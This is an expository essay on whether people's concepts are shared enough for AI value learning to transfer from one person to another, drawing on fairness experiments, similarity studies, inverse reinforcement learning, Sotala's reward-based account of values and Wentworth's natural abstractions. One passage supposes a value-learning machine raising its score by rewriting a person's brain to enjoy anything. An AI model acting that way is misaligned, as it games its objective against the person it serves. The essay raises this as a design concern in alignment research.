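# Whether people share enough conceptual structure for AI to learn human values from data about individuals

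## Concepts, values and data about one person

Value learning is the part of AI research that tries to make machines infer what people want from their choices, their words and sometimes recordings of their brains. This evidence comes from particular people, but the machine eventually has to act for someone else. How much of what it learns about one person applies to another depends on how far the two share the same concepts.

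Two hypothetical people, Nora and Paul, both say they value fairness. Each hears about two workers who did the same job online, after which a lottery gave one of them six dollars and the other nothing. Nora and Paul can each move money from the winner to the loser. Nora gives each worker three dollars. Paul moves nothing, because he thinks both workers had the same chance and the winner now owns the money. An AI trained only on data about Nora would wrongly predict that Paul would split the money too, and it would make a second error if it then inferred that he doesn't care about fairness.

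Nora and Paul are fictional, but in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden gave 2,000 people in the United States and Norway similar choices involving real workers and real money. In their terms, an egalitarian wants equal pay whatever the source of the gap. A meritocrat accepts a gap that comes from productivity but rejects one that comes from luck. A libertarian accepts both. They estimate that 87% of the people who made these choices hold one of these views. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries and found that countries differ largely over whether a gap due to luck is fair, which is also what Nora and Paul disagree about.

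### Concepts and values

A concept is a person's mental representation of a kind of thing. It governs how she sorts, compares and reasons about things of that kind. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, call concepts the building blocks of thoughts and describe this mental view of them as the default in cognitive science. Some philosophers have instead used the word for an abstract object that everybody grasps in common. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, leave that dispute open and study each person's private understanding. They divide it into an intension (the properties that make something fall under the concept) and an extension (the things that do fall under it). If Paul's intension of "fair" includes an equal chance for everyone, the lottery result may well belong in his extension,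 though it may not belong in Nora's.

Conceptual structure means the relations among a person's concepts, such as which ones she treats as similar. A value is something she counts for or against an outcome, together with how much it counts. The model that Almås and colleagues use separates these two parts into the share a person thinks fair and the weight she gives fairness against efficiency. When moving money doesn't reduce the total, the model predicts that she will give the loser the share she thinks fair, however little she cares about fairness. Her choice depends on the weight only when moving money reduces the total, so in one version of the experiment the winner lost two dollars for every dollar the loser received. Even then, the weight can't be inferred from a libertarian's choice, because he thinks leaving the money alone is fair and doing so also avoids any loss.

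A clash of values does not show that people have different concepts. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, point out that a meritocrat who thinks an income gap reflects luck will call it unfair, while a meritocrat who thinks the same gap reflects performance will call it fair. These two may share every concept and every value and differ only in what they believe caused the gap. In the lottery experiment everyone knew where the money came from, so a belief of that kind can't explain the difference between Nora and Paul. They could still have the same concepts of luck, earning and an equal split, but care about different ones.

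Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, rely on this point when they argue that AI systems need human concepts before they can adopt human values. People disagree about values, often violently, but in their view people already conceive of the world in largely similar ways. They also describe a case where concepts differ. A young child thinks a tall thin glass holds more juice than a short wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult who both want equal shares may then disagree about how much to pour into each glass, because the child lacks the adult's concept of volume. Rane and colleagues assume that adults share concepts more than they measure it, and they concede that shared experience often fails to settle what two people mean by "love" or "democracy".

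There are three separate questions about Nora and Paul: whether they have the same concepts, whether they give those concepts the same importance, and whether someone could translate Paul's concepts into Nora's.

### Indirect evidence

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* that psychology has no complete account of how people represent concepts, so researchers can measure concepts only indirectly.

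One such measure is the similarity judgment. A researcher asks whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale, and enough such answers produce a similarity structure, a table of the distances between items. Multidimensional scaling turns the table into a map on which similar items lie close together. *Inverse MDS* explains that similarity judgments are attractive because the person judging, rather than the researcher, decides which properties matter and how much each one counts. The drawback is that the answers don't name those properties, so somebody has to guess them from the map. The answers also change with the respect in which people compare the items, since a penguin swims like a whale but has feathers like a chicken.

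Feature ratings have the opposite strength, because each property has a name from the start. Marti and colleagues asked one group of people to list features and another to rate how well each feature applied, for example whether a penguin is "majestic". But if a person compares animals by a feature that nobody listed, the ratings won't show it.

Researchers can build the same kind of table from brain recordings as from similarity judgments by comparing the activity that the two items in each pair evoke. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* compares tables from individual people's judgments with tables from brain regions and computer models. The sixteen participants' judgments were mostly similar. Of the 120 possible pairs of participants, all but two had tables that correlated significantly above zero. One outlier had arranged the objects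 by shape instead of meaning. But a recording can show that a person's brain responds differently to two objects without showing that the person uses the difference when judging or choosing.

Choices are the evidence closest to values, but also the hardest to interpret, because a single choice reflects concepts, beliefs and weights all at once. The standard tool for separating them is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary planning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and looks for the actions that earn the most. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a person's actions to the reward function behind them. The researcher has to assume something about how the person plans, for instance that she usually picks the option she expects to be best but sometimes slips. A program then searches for rewards that would make her behaviour likely. *Efficient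 Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes these rewards as a basis for judging what would happen if her circumstances changed. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour, which is why *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed. Paul's choice fits a reward for respecting ownership, a reward for making winners rich, and a reward function that gives every outcome the same number, which makes all actions equally good. A wrong assumption about how he plans can also lead to the wrong reward, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats a correct model of the person as instrumental to finding the right one.

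A reward function depends on concepts because it can only assign numbers to outcomes that somebody has described. If the description lists just the dollars each worker ends up with, the function cannot represent "both had the same chance", however many of Paul's choices the machine observes. This might not matter for a machine that merely imitated Paul in familiar situations. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a harder goal, a function that captures what people care about well enough for a machine to pursue it better than they could themselves. Such a machine would act in situations where Paul never chose anything, and a property missing from the description could then do real damage.

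### What two people might share

A common representation is a single space in which a researcher can place and compare several people's concepts. Its dimensions are the properties people use to compare things, such as size or whether a reward came from luck. Nora and Paul could relate to such a space in several ways.

People might use the same dimensions and give them the same weights. A machine could then study Nora and apply what it learned to Paul, correcting only for his factual beliefs. The lottery example already rules this out for fairness, at least between some people.

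Nora and Paul might share the same dimensions but weight them differently. INDSCAL, an older form of multidimensional scaling, is based on this idea. It builds one map for everybody, then stretches or shrinks each dimension by a personal weight before measuring distances. A machine could learn the map once, from many people, and would then need only enough evidence about Paul to estimate his weights, since it couldn't reuse Nora's.

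The problem can be worse for values, because a person's weight on a dimension can change sign in a preference, whereas in a similarity judgment it can only fall to zero, where the person ignores the dimension. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, tested for such reversals in ten public datasets covering about 20,000 raters. For faces, people differed in how much each dimension counted, but he detected no reversals. In one dataset, 60 people each rated the attractiveness of 5,500 faces, and nobody's weights pointed against the population's. For artworks, 28% of raters fell on the opposite side from the population along a dimension running from abstract to figurative. They formed the tail of one continuous distribution. A model that used the right dimension but assumed the average direction would serve those raters worse than a model with no information at all.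 The rate of reversals also depended on who did the rating. When 129 students in Japan and China rated some of the same artworks, 3.1% had weights that pointed against the population's overall, compared with 9.6% in the original sample.

Or they might compare things along different dimensions. *MM-MDS*, a database of similarity ratings, gives the example of teddy bears, where one person may notice whether a bear is wearing clothes and another may ignore it. If Paul relies on a property that is missing from the map, any choice of weights will reproduce his judgments only by luck. The machine would have to find the property in Paul's data or find a way to translate between his structure and Nora's.

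It isn't always clear whether people use different dimensions or give different weights to the same ones. The participant who arranged objects by shape seems to use a different dimension from everyone else, but a map that included shape could give that person a large weight on shape and almost none on meaning. A map with enough dimensions can fit everybody if many of the weights are zero, but then the claim that people share dimensions means very little, and most of the saving in data is lost. The claim is useful when a few dimensions learned from other people predict what a new person will do.

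A common space does not by itself show that people share anything, because a language model can assign a point in it to any sentence. Durstewitz and Buehler asked 125 people to define nine everyday concepts, such as "plant", "jacket" and "chess", and used a language model to turn each definition into a point in one space. In a better test, participants then saw two descriptions for each concept (a tall oak or a potted orchid, for "plant") and picked the one closer to their own understanding. They chose the description nearer to their own definition 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers used another participant's definition instead, the figure was 60.6%. For these everyday concepts, then, people's choices were nearly as predictable from someone else's definition as from their own. Both figures may be inflated because answers to some items were lopsided;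 in one, 114 of 115 people chose the same description. The nine concepts did not include fairness. In a companion paper with the same main title, Durstewitz (2026) asks whether judges or trained economists represent fairness differently from the public, but does not test this.

### Averages and individuals

Individual-level data means enough observations of one person to fit a model of that person rather than the group they belong to. The difference matters because an average over people may not describe any of them. Suppose Nora compares animals only by where they live and Paul only by size, and each scores pairs of animals 0 for "alike" or 1 for "different". When they disagree about a pair, their average score is 0.5, which neither of them gave.

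| Pair | Nora (habitat) | Paul (size) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale and sardine | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Whale and elephant | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Whale and mouse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Elephant and mouse | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sardine and mouse | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Elephant and sardine | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nora, who compares animals only by habitat, says without hesitation that a whale is more like a sardine than an elephant. Paul compares them only by size and is equally quick to choose the elephant. Averaging their judgments produces an "average person" who uses both habitat and size and can't decide. Marti and colleagues credit the psychologists Tucker and Messick with an early warning that the "average person" in such data may resemble no actual participant.

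The same thing happens with money. Almås and colleagues report that across all versions of the American and Norwegian experiment, 52.8% of people split the pay equally and 23.6% moved nothing. The worker who started with nothing received 34% on average. A machine that learned the average would predict that people give that worker about a third, which is wrong for the more than three quarters who split the pay equally or moved nothing.

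Researchers often pool people because they have no alternative. Izydorczyk and Bröder (2026), in *Food, mammals, & countries*, collected similarity ratings for 80 foods, 80 mammals and 80 countries. Eighty items make 3,160 pairs, far too many for one sitting, so each participant rated 158. The resulting maps use roughly 25 to 33 ratings per pair, and no participant rated every pair. The limit is even tighter in the fairness experiment, where each person made only one choice. Someone who split lottery money equally could be an egalitarian or a meritocrat, and researchers could tell which only if she had also divided earned money. Almås and colleagues therefore estimate the share of meritocrats by subtracting the share of people who favoured the lucky worker in one group from the share who favoured the more productive worker in another. This gives 37.5% for the United States and 42.5% for Norway,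 but doesn't show which individuals are meritocrats.

How much data one person has to supply depends on what she shares with others. Higashi could estimate a new person's weights from 10 to 20 judgments because his models had already learned the dimensions from other people. Among 1,682 people who arranged faces by apparent personality, personal weights raised the correlation between predicted and actual distances from 0.295 to 0.338, a real but small improvement. A correlation of 0.338 is reasonable for this task, since half of a person's own arrangements predicted the other half with a correlation of only 0.309. The same number of judgments would presumably be much less informative about someone whose dimensions the models had never learned.

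## Sotala's proposal to find a person's values in their concepts

A machine can record that Paul left the lottery money where it was without learning why he thinks that was fair. Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, tried to fill this gap in value learning in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016). He argues that a person's values are concepts that have picked up a good or bad feeling from the rewards that came with them. If he is right, a machine can't learn what Paul values without learning how Paul sorts situations into kinds, and it can reuse the result for Nora only if she sorts them in a similar way.

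### Preferences as a black box

Economists usually represent what someone wants with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. They build it from the person's preferences between pairs of options, where the person either prefers one option or is indifferent. A preference of this kind maps the state of the person and the world to a decision. Economists find this convenient because they can ignore the process in between, but Sotala thinks a value learner has to take that process into account.

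One of his examples is a test for young children called Less Is More. A child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and she gets whichever tray she doesn't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. A machine that assumed they were pointing to get what they wanted would conclude that they want fewer treats. Adults have similar conflicts. A drug addict may want the drug and also want to stop wanting it, and a single ranking of outcomes can't represent both desires. Choices also don't show whether a person likes what she wants. Wanting and liking depend on distinct brain processes, and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other, so someone may keep choosing a thing she no longer enjoys.

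His main example concerns new situations. American law once held that a landowner controlled everything above his land to "an indefinite extent, upwards". Once aircraft existed, that rule would have made every flight across the country a series of trespasses. Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1946. Sotala guesses that the new rule took away little that landowners cared about and made air travel possible. A machine that had stored the old preference without the reasons for it couldn't have worked out that this part of ownership was open to change. The court's decision fits his guess quite well. It still ruled for the landowner, a chicken farmer, because military planes flew so low that he could no longer raise chickens on his land.

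Inverse reinforcement learning does infer a reward function from a person's choices, so it isn't a black box in quite the same sense. Sotala compares his account with a 2015 proposal by Eren Sezener, in which a machine searches all possible programs for the one that generates a person's rewards. The search could in principle find any value that a computer can represent. But it favours programs only for their simplicity, and Sotala doubts that this is enough to find the values people actually have. The program it finds would also handle aircraft correctly only if it happened to generalise as a human does.

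### From reward to value

Sotala's own account starts from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent can learn to collect reward in an environment it doesn't yet understand. Animals can't observe their lifetime reproductive success, so evolution has to reward them for things that used to go along with it, such as eating. He takes a formal version of this idea from Singh and colleagues. Put an agent with reward function r into an environment e, drawn from the range E that its species encounters, and call the resulting life history h. If F(h) measures how well the agent reproduced, the best reward function is

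r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)], with the average taken over environments e from E.

The best reward function is the one that makes agents with it reproduce most successfully on average, and Sotala expects evolution to favour reward functions close to it. Such functions can reward more than food and sex. In one simulation, agents had no way to raise their fitness during the first half of their lives, and the best reward function rewarded them for practising simple skills they would need later. He offers this as a reason why children enjoy play.

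In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the total reward an agent can expect from then on, given how it behaves. Suppose a child gets food in the kitchen. She gets none in the hall or at the back door, but each is one move from the kitchen. Sotala expects a successful learner to form one concept for all the situations that are a single action away from the reward. That concept should also be closer to the concept of the reward than to the concept of a situation many actions away.

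Sotala's evidence is an agent that DeepMind trained to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, the agent's internal representations put screens close together if they had similar expected future scores, even when they looked different, and kept screens apart if they looked alike but had different expected scores. This shows that reward can organise a representation. The evidence about people is weaker, because DeepMind trained the agent only to predict future score, whereas a child also learns much about things that never bring her reward.

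Sotala then proposes that the brain stores at least part of this value function as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with a concept. If so, the feeling should change with the state of the body, as it does in rats, which normally dislike very salty water but come to like it when they are short of salt. The feeling should also spread backwards to whatever leads up to a reward or punishment. Someone afraid of snakes may start to avoid zoos, and later any friend who might suggest going to one.

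Sotala proposes that human values are "concepts which abstract over situations in which we've previously received rewards", and that people come to value these concepts for their own sake. For example, a boy might at first like visiting his grandmother because she gives him cake. If he would still want to visit after the cake stopped, the visits have become an intrinsic value. Otherwise, they are only instrumental.

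A machine built on these ideas would first find out what a person experiences as rewarding, then map her concepts and the feeling attached to each, and use the map to rank outcomes. For something new, it would estimate how much reward she would get from living with it, and therefore how she would come to feel about it. The machine could then score well by rewriting her brain to enjoy anything. To prevent this, Sotala proposes having it judge its actions by her present values, which rewriting her brain would presumably conflict with.

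Sotala acknowledges that his account is too vague to make new predictions and that it wouldn't have predicted the finding that less emotional people give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. He focuses on liking rather than wanting because values that involve liking seem more important to him, and he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

### What follows for Nora and Paul

Sotala's account implies that people who inherit the same rewards and grow up in similar surroundings will form similar concepts. Everyone gets hungry and, as a child, depends on adults for food, so "food" and "parent" should group much the same situations for everybody. People with different histories of reward should form less similar concepts.

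Suppose Nora shared a room with her sister, and their quarrels over sweets ended only when somebody split the sweets equally. Paul's family played cards for small change, and anyone who asked for their money back spoiled the evening. Both children disliked quarrels and enjoyed company, so their inherited rewards were the same. As adults, Nora sees the lottery as another case of unequal sweets and Paul sees it as another card game.

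Nora and Paul could also group the lottery with the same cases and differ only in how they feel about that group. Sotala explicitly allows for this when he discusses individual variation. Paul's choice would look the same either way, so a machine would need other evidence, such as his answers about which situations resemble the lottery. If his grouping matches Nora's, the machine can keep the concepts it learned from her and re-estimate only the feelings.

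This makes it harder to teach a machine human concepts first and human values afterwards, the order that Rane and colleagues recommend. If rewards help determine which situations Paul groups together, then his concepts already contain some of what the machine needs to learn about his values.

Culture can supply a whole system of rewards. Sotala cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's example of temples in Orissa, India, where dogs and foreigners may come near the entrance, bathed worshippers may enter the courtyard, and only the priest may enter the inner sanctum. A child who grows up with such rules needs concepts that link each degree of purity to the right behaviour, and those concepts may later make ideas of sacredness seem self-evident. Someone raised elsewhere could inherit the same capacity for disgust but lack these concepts.

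### The evolutionary argument

All this assumes that people start with the same rewards and the same way of learning. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* that evolution makes such similarity nearly unavoidable. A complex adaptation, such as the eye, depends on many genes working together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If the necessary genes varied much from person to person, hardly anyone would inherit the full set.

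In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with numbers. If an adaptation needs six genes and each is independently present in 10% of the population, the chance of having all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Even if each gene is present in 90% of people, only about 53% have all six, and at 99% about 94% do. A gene that depends on others therefore gives little advantage until those others are almost universal. Yudkowsky concludes that people differ the way birds of one species do, where all have wings but some have slightly smoother feathers.

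People still vary a great deal genetically, and Tooby and Cosmides explain much of this variation as a defence against parasites. They compare people to three houses with the same layout, built of wood, brick and stone. Termites that eat the wooden house can't eat the brick one, but the rooms serve the same purposes in all three. On this account, most inherited psychological differences should be differences of degree or side effects of the defence, rather than differences in design.

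Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay raised good objections. A gene can spread when only 20% of the population has the gene it depends on, provided it does no harm in everyone else. This is less effective when a gene depends on several others. If it needs five, each present in 20% of people, only about one carrier in 3,000 would benefit. Selection can also preserve variety indefinitely when a gene helps its carriers only while it is rare. Fost (2014) argues in *Are there psychological species?* that people differ in the processes they reason with, and that these processes are heritable and open to selection. Two such people might form different concepts even from the same experience. None of this makes wholly separate human designs likely, but a claim that people have "the same" design has to allow for some inherited variation in how they learn.

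The more serious limit on the argument comes from Tooby and Cosmides' own distinction between innate psychology, which they think is universal, and manifest psychology, which is what the innate mechanisms produce in particular circumstances. For example, a female ant becomes a worker or a queen depending on her diet, though the same mechanism responds to the diet in both cases. Learned concepts belong to manifest psychology. In the comments, Yudkowsky likewise exempts human ideas and artefacts from the argument, because people can change many parts of an idea at once without waiting for each part to spread. The argument therefore supports a common set of basic rewards and a common ability to learn, but not a common concept of ownership.

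### Natural abstractions

Concepts might also match because the structure of the world makes some ways of dividing it up better than others. In 2015, Sotala considered whether there might be one best way to organise the data for a given task and kind of data, so that even minds with different mechanisms would arrive at it.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed a more general version, the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction is a summary that leaves out detail. If X is everything about some system and Y is something far away from it, a good summary f(X) predicts Y as well as the full description does:

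P(Y | f(X)) = P(Y | X).

The temperature of the water in a kettle may matter to somebody across the room, but the position of each molecule doesn't. The hypothesis is that most of the physical world can be described by short summaries like temperature, that very different minds will discover the same summaries, and that these include most everyday human concepts.

Wentworth gives values a smaller role than Sotala does, since they influence which concepts a mind picks up but don't create the options. An alien with no interest in the Earth's surface would have no concept of a tree. If it became interested, Wentworth would expect it to arrive at roughly our concept, because the available concepts are separate from one another and no useful concept is only slightly different from "tree".

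One objection is that concepts may be like the palette a program chooses when it compresses a picture of a dog to 100 colours. The best palette depends slightly on the angle of the picture, the measure of error and the program, so concepts might also vary slightly with each person's goals and experience. Wentworth replies that small shifts don't matter. Different programs that sort the same scattered points into clusters will draw slightly different edges, but they'll find one of a few arrangements, perhaps six small clusters or two large ones.

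That would help a machine a lot, but it wouldn't settle what any one person thinks. Grouping animals by habitat and grouping them by size could both be natural, and Nora and Paul would still disagree about the whale. But the machine would have only a short list of candidates to consider, and it might need only a few of Paul's answers to find the right one. Views about fairness look a little like this, since most people in the American and Norwegian experiment fitted one of three categories, but the researchers had chosen those categories in advance. It's also less clear what "far away" means for fairness than for a kettle.

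Wentworth's view also leads to a different reading of the aircraft case. Sotala thinks the concept of landownership changed to serve a new purpose, whereas on Wentworth's view people already had a workable concept and had merely defined it badly. If Sotala is right, a machine has to learn what people use a concept for before it can predict how the concept will change. On Wentworth's view, it could learn the concept from ordinary examples and give the legal definition less weight.

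### From a shared way of learning to shared concepts

In an earlier paper, *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI*, Sotala reviewed evidence that the brain forms concepts by a fairly small set of rules. He hoped that an AI with similar rules would learn similar concepts, though he named the human body and social learning as possible complications. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a related view that the brain has a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the neocortex, whose structure is much the same throughout. The learning part produces little of use at birth and gradually finds patterns in experience.

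If that is correct, sharing the learning part guarantees very little about what people learn. Traditional Pacific navigators, for instance, follow a voyage by picturing a third island off to one side and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it sometimes doesn't exist. The navigators had great trouble with Western maps that show the sea from above. Both groups had human brains and were thinking about the same sea, but they had learned different tools for navigating it.

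Shared human nature may do more to make people's concepts translatable than to make them identical. In a talk called *Alignment and Interpretability*, the AI researcher Been Kim describes the Korean concept of jeong, a feeling somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. She says an outsider would have to learn a lot about Korean culture to understand it properly, which a person with the usual human attachments can presumably do. A machine that had studied only people without the concept would lack that cultural background, and it couldn't recover jeong by adjusting how much weight it gave to "love" and "liking".

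Researchers have to measure how often adults' concepts differ this much, since none of these arguments gives a number. The arguments do suggest that people will agree more in their concepts of faces, falling objects and hunger, which are part of nearly every childhood, than in their concepts of purity rules and card games, which fewer children encounter.

### Reading values from the brain

Since choices show so little of a person's concepts and feelings, some researchers hope to find them in the brain. A machine that does inverse reinforcement learning has to start with a guess about what people want. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017) makes the modest proposal that neuropsychology could improve this guess, so the machine would need fewer examples. The guess would combine values that humans share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of culture. The evolutionary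 argument supports the mammalian values most and the cultural ones least, for which a machine would still need a lot of data about the individual.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) proposes the more ambitious goal of inferring the brain's reward functions from behaviour, anatomy and neural recordings together. Developers could then build the useful ones into AI systems and leave out those behind aggression or power-seeking. Someone would still have to decide which ones to leave out, because recordings can't determine that. *EA's brain-over-body bias and the embodied value problem* objects to considering only the brain, because the body's other organs also have evolved goals. On Sotala's account, such goals would count only if they produced rewards, as an empty stomach does.

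The essay *Neuroscience and Alignment* presents the brain as an example of a system with human values, which researchers could study directly with little need for philosophy. This approach relies on the hope that the brain keeps values, or whatever generates them, separate enough to be understood without understanding everything else. Otherwise, the essay concludes, only a simulation of an entire human brain would be aligned. One commenter replied that even if values are separable in principle, they might be impossible to find without first deciding what counts as a value. Another compared moral reasoning to a puddle, which fits its hole because the hole shaped it, and suggested that the same reasoning might no longer fit if moved into a much larger brain.

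Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about a simpler kind of value, how much someone wants an option in an experiment. The activity of many neurons rises and falls with this value, including neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Many neuroeconomists take this to mean that the function of certain neurons or regions is to encode value. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, consider the alternative that the brain doesn't represent value at all. Part of their case, included in a longer extract in Marginal Revolution's *Does economic value reside in the brain?* (2020), comes from economics, where the definition of value limits what anyone can learn about its basis in the brain. Economists infer value from choices, and a person's choices can fit a utility function even if nothing in her head computes one, much as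 a thrown ball follows a parabola without solving an equation.

Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex to choose between things whose value they have experienced directly. They favour the view that the region represents the structure of a task, which helps predict outcomes, including valuable ones. This may be compatible with the view that it signals value, because a network that worked out an option's value from its attributes would contain traces of both. Bain, McCay and Singh (2026), in *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?*, expect better devices to supply far more brain data, which could improve models of the brain that AI researchers might use. More data might help settle what the region does, but researchers would still have to choose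 between a signal for wanting and a signal for liking.

A perfect reading of the value signal would show how strongly Paul prefers to leave the lottery money alone, but a number for each option wouldn't explain his preference. Sotala's machine would also have to find the structure behind the numbers, including whether Paul had grouped the lottery with card games or with unequal sweets.

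## How many concepts of "finch" or "Joe Biden" people hold

A machine could learn which situations Paul groups with the lottery by asking him which ones resemble it. Marti and colleagues asked people similar questions about ten animals and ten American politicians to estimate how many different concepts share a word such as "finch" or a name such as "Joe Biden". They found at least ten to thirty, even for common nouns, so two people would usually have different ones. The experiments show stable differences between people, but the number depends heavily on the method of counting, and people could produce the same differences by giving different importance to the same properties.

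### The two experiments

In 2019, Marti and colleagues recruited 1,799 people in the United States online, about 90 for each animal or politician. Each person received one target, such as the finch, and judged which of two other animals was more similar to it, such as a whale or a penguin. They did this twice for each of the 36 possible pairs of the other nine animals. With each answer, they also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

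People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so random clicking can't explain most of the disagreement between them. But this doesn't show that they had different concepts of a finch. Someone who takes "more similar" to mean "closer in size" will probably do so both times, and may still know, like everyone else, that finches and penguins are both birds.

In the second experiment, in 2021, sixteen people listed adjectives as features of the animals or the politicians. Another 1,000 people then said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to two of the animals or two of the politicians. They too answered every question twice, and they gave the same answer 86% of the time. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were split over whether seals are graceful. Most agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but they were split over whether he is interesting. Marti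 and colleagues acknowledge that these people may have disagreed about what "interesting" means rather than about Trump.

### Sorting people into clusters

To count the concepts behind a word, Marti and colleagues sorted the people who had judged it into clusters with similar answers and treated each cluster as one concept. Their statistical model, a Chinese restaurant process, doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance. The name comes from a picture of customers who enter a restaurant one at a time. Each customer either joins an occupied table, with a chance proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new one. In the version they used, the tenth customer has a one in ten chance of starting a new table and the fiftieth has a one in fifty chance. If n people sit at k tables with x₁, x₂, …, xₖ people each, the probability of that arrangement is

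(x₁ − 1)! × (x₂ − 1)! × … × (xₖ − 1)! / n!

This is only the starting assumption, before any answers come in. For 90 people it gives an average of about five tables.

The model then updates the odds using participants' answers. Each cluster has its own probability that a member will choose the whale or the penguin on each question, and most of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Marti and colleagues set the noise level so that two members of a cluster would agree on 88% of questions, which is as often as one person gives the same answer when asked a question again.

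The model requires a lot of agreement to put two people in the same cluster. Suppose only Nora and Paul had taken part. With these settings, each question they agree on multiplies the odds that they share a concept by 1.76, and each question they disagree on divides the odds by 4.1. They would have to agree on at least 26 of the 36 questions for one cluster to be more likely than two under the model.

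With samples of up to 100 people per word, the similarity judgments produced 5 to 13 clusters for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. The feature ratings produced 6 to 11 for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians. Marti and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.92 between the two experiments' lists of cluster counts for each word. But cosine similarity is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers, and lists drawn at random from these ranges would typically score about 0.9 too. The two experiments produced roughly similar numbers of clusters, but the 0.92 is no evidence that the words with the most clusters in one experiment also had the most in the other.

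### Concepts outside the sample

Ninety people can't reveal every concept in a country, so Marti and colleagues borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If a survey finds many species only once, it has probably missed others. For n people in S clusters, of which f₁ contain one person and f₂ contain two, the estimated total is

S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂).

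Suppose 100 people fall into 10 clusters, including four with one person each and two with two people each. The estimated total is 10 + 0.99 × 16/4 = 13.96, or about 14 concepts, so the survey has probably missed four. Marti and colleagues then apply a correction based on the number of clusters with three and four people. If there is one cluster of each size, the correction raises the estimate to 14.7.

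A few unusual people can change the estimated number of concepts a lot. If one of the four people who were each alone in a cluster had been clicking at random, leaving that person out would lower the first estimate from 14 to 11. The clustering model cannot allow for such a person because it assumes everyone is equally reliable. The published estimates go up to 50 concepts per word for the similarity judgments and 66 for the features, and the highest ones are probably the least secure.

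The number of concepts is also a poor guide to how often people share one. Suppose the two largest clusters in the example contain 50 and 35 people. Two people chosen at random would then belong to the same cluster 37% of the time, no matter how many rare concepts the formula added. This probability matters more than the number of concepts when an AI has to apply what it learned from one person to another. Marti and colleagues estimated it at 14–70% for the animals and 13–33% for the politicians. So for at least one animal, most pairs of people shared a concept.

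Penguins were at the low end. In Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, Celeste Kidd, one of the researchers, put the chance that two people share the same concept of a penguin at about 12%. For example, she said, people disagree about whether penguins are heavy, "presumably because they haven't lifted a penguin". That is a difference in knowledge, which weighing a penguin could settle, and a machine could correct for it without learning a new concept.

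Most people know who Joe Biden is, but some may call him and another politician similar because they like or dislike both. If feelings help shape concepts, as Sotala argues, a machine couldn't separate people's feelings from their concepts using similarity judgments alone.

### How often two people agree

Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50% and ranged from 33% to 62% across the words. They take this to mean that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. But the figure can't be an ordinary rate of agreement. If a share p of people give one answer and the rest give the other, two people picked at random agree with probability

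p² + (1 − p)².

Two people picked at random will give the same answer to a yes-or-no question at least half the time. In a sample of 90, where nobody is compared with herself, the minimum is 49.4%. Average agreement therefore can't be 33% for any word, and an overall average of 50% would require almost every question to split people evenly.

On some questions, people agreed only about half the time. In *How Much Do We Agree on What Words Mean?*, Lupyan, Piantadosi and colleagues report that 44% of people thought a seal was more like a whale than a penguin, so two people would give the same answer about 51% of the time. On other questions, more than 80% of people gave the same answer. The clusters also imply that average agreement is above 50%. People in the same cluster agree about 88% of the time. Even if people from different clusters agreed only half the time, overall agreement would be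 about 55% for the word with the lowest chance of a shared concept and 77% for the word with the highest.

The paper's main text calls the 50% figure "intersubject reliability" without defining it. It could be a correlation. *Avoiding Conflict* (Kabbach and Herbelot, 2021) cites earlier experiments with similar three-word questions in which agreement ranged from 0.45 to 0.66, and 0.45 can't be an ordinary rate of agreement either. If the 50% is a correlation, two people gave the same answer about 75% of the time, assuming both answers were equally common. The figure could also be the average share of people who chose whichever animal came first in the data. That average would be near 50% however much people agreed, and the share could easily vary from 33% to 62% between words. In either case, the figure doesn't show that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree.

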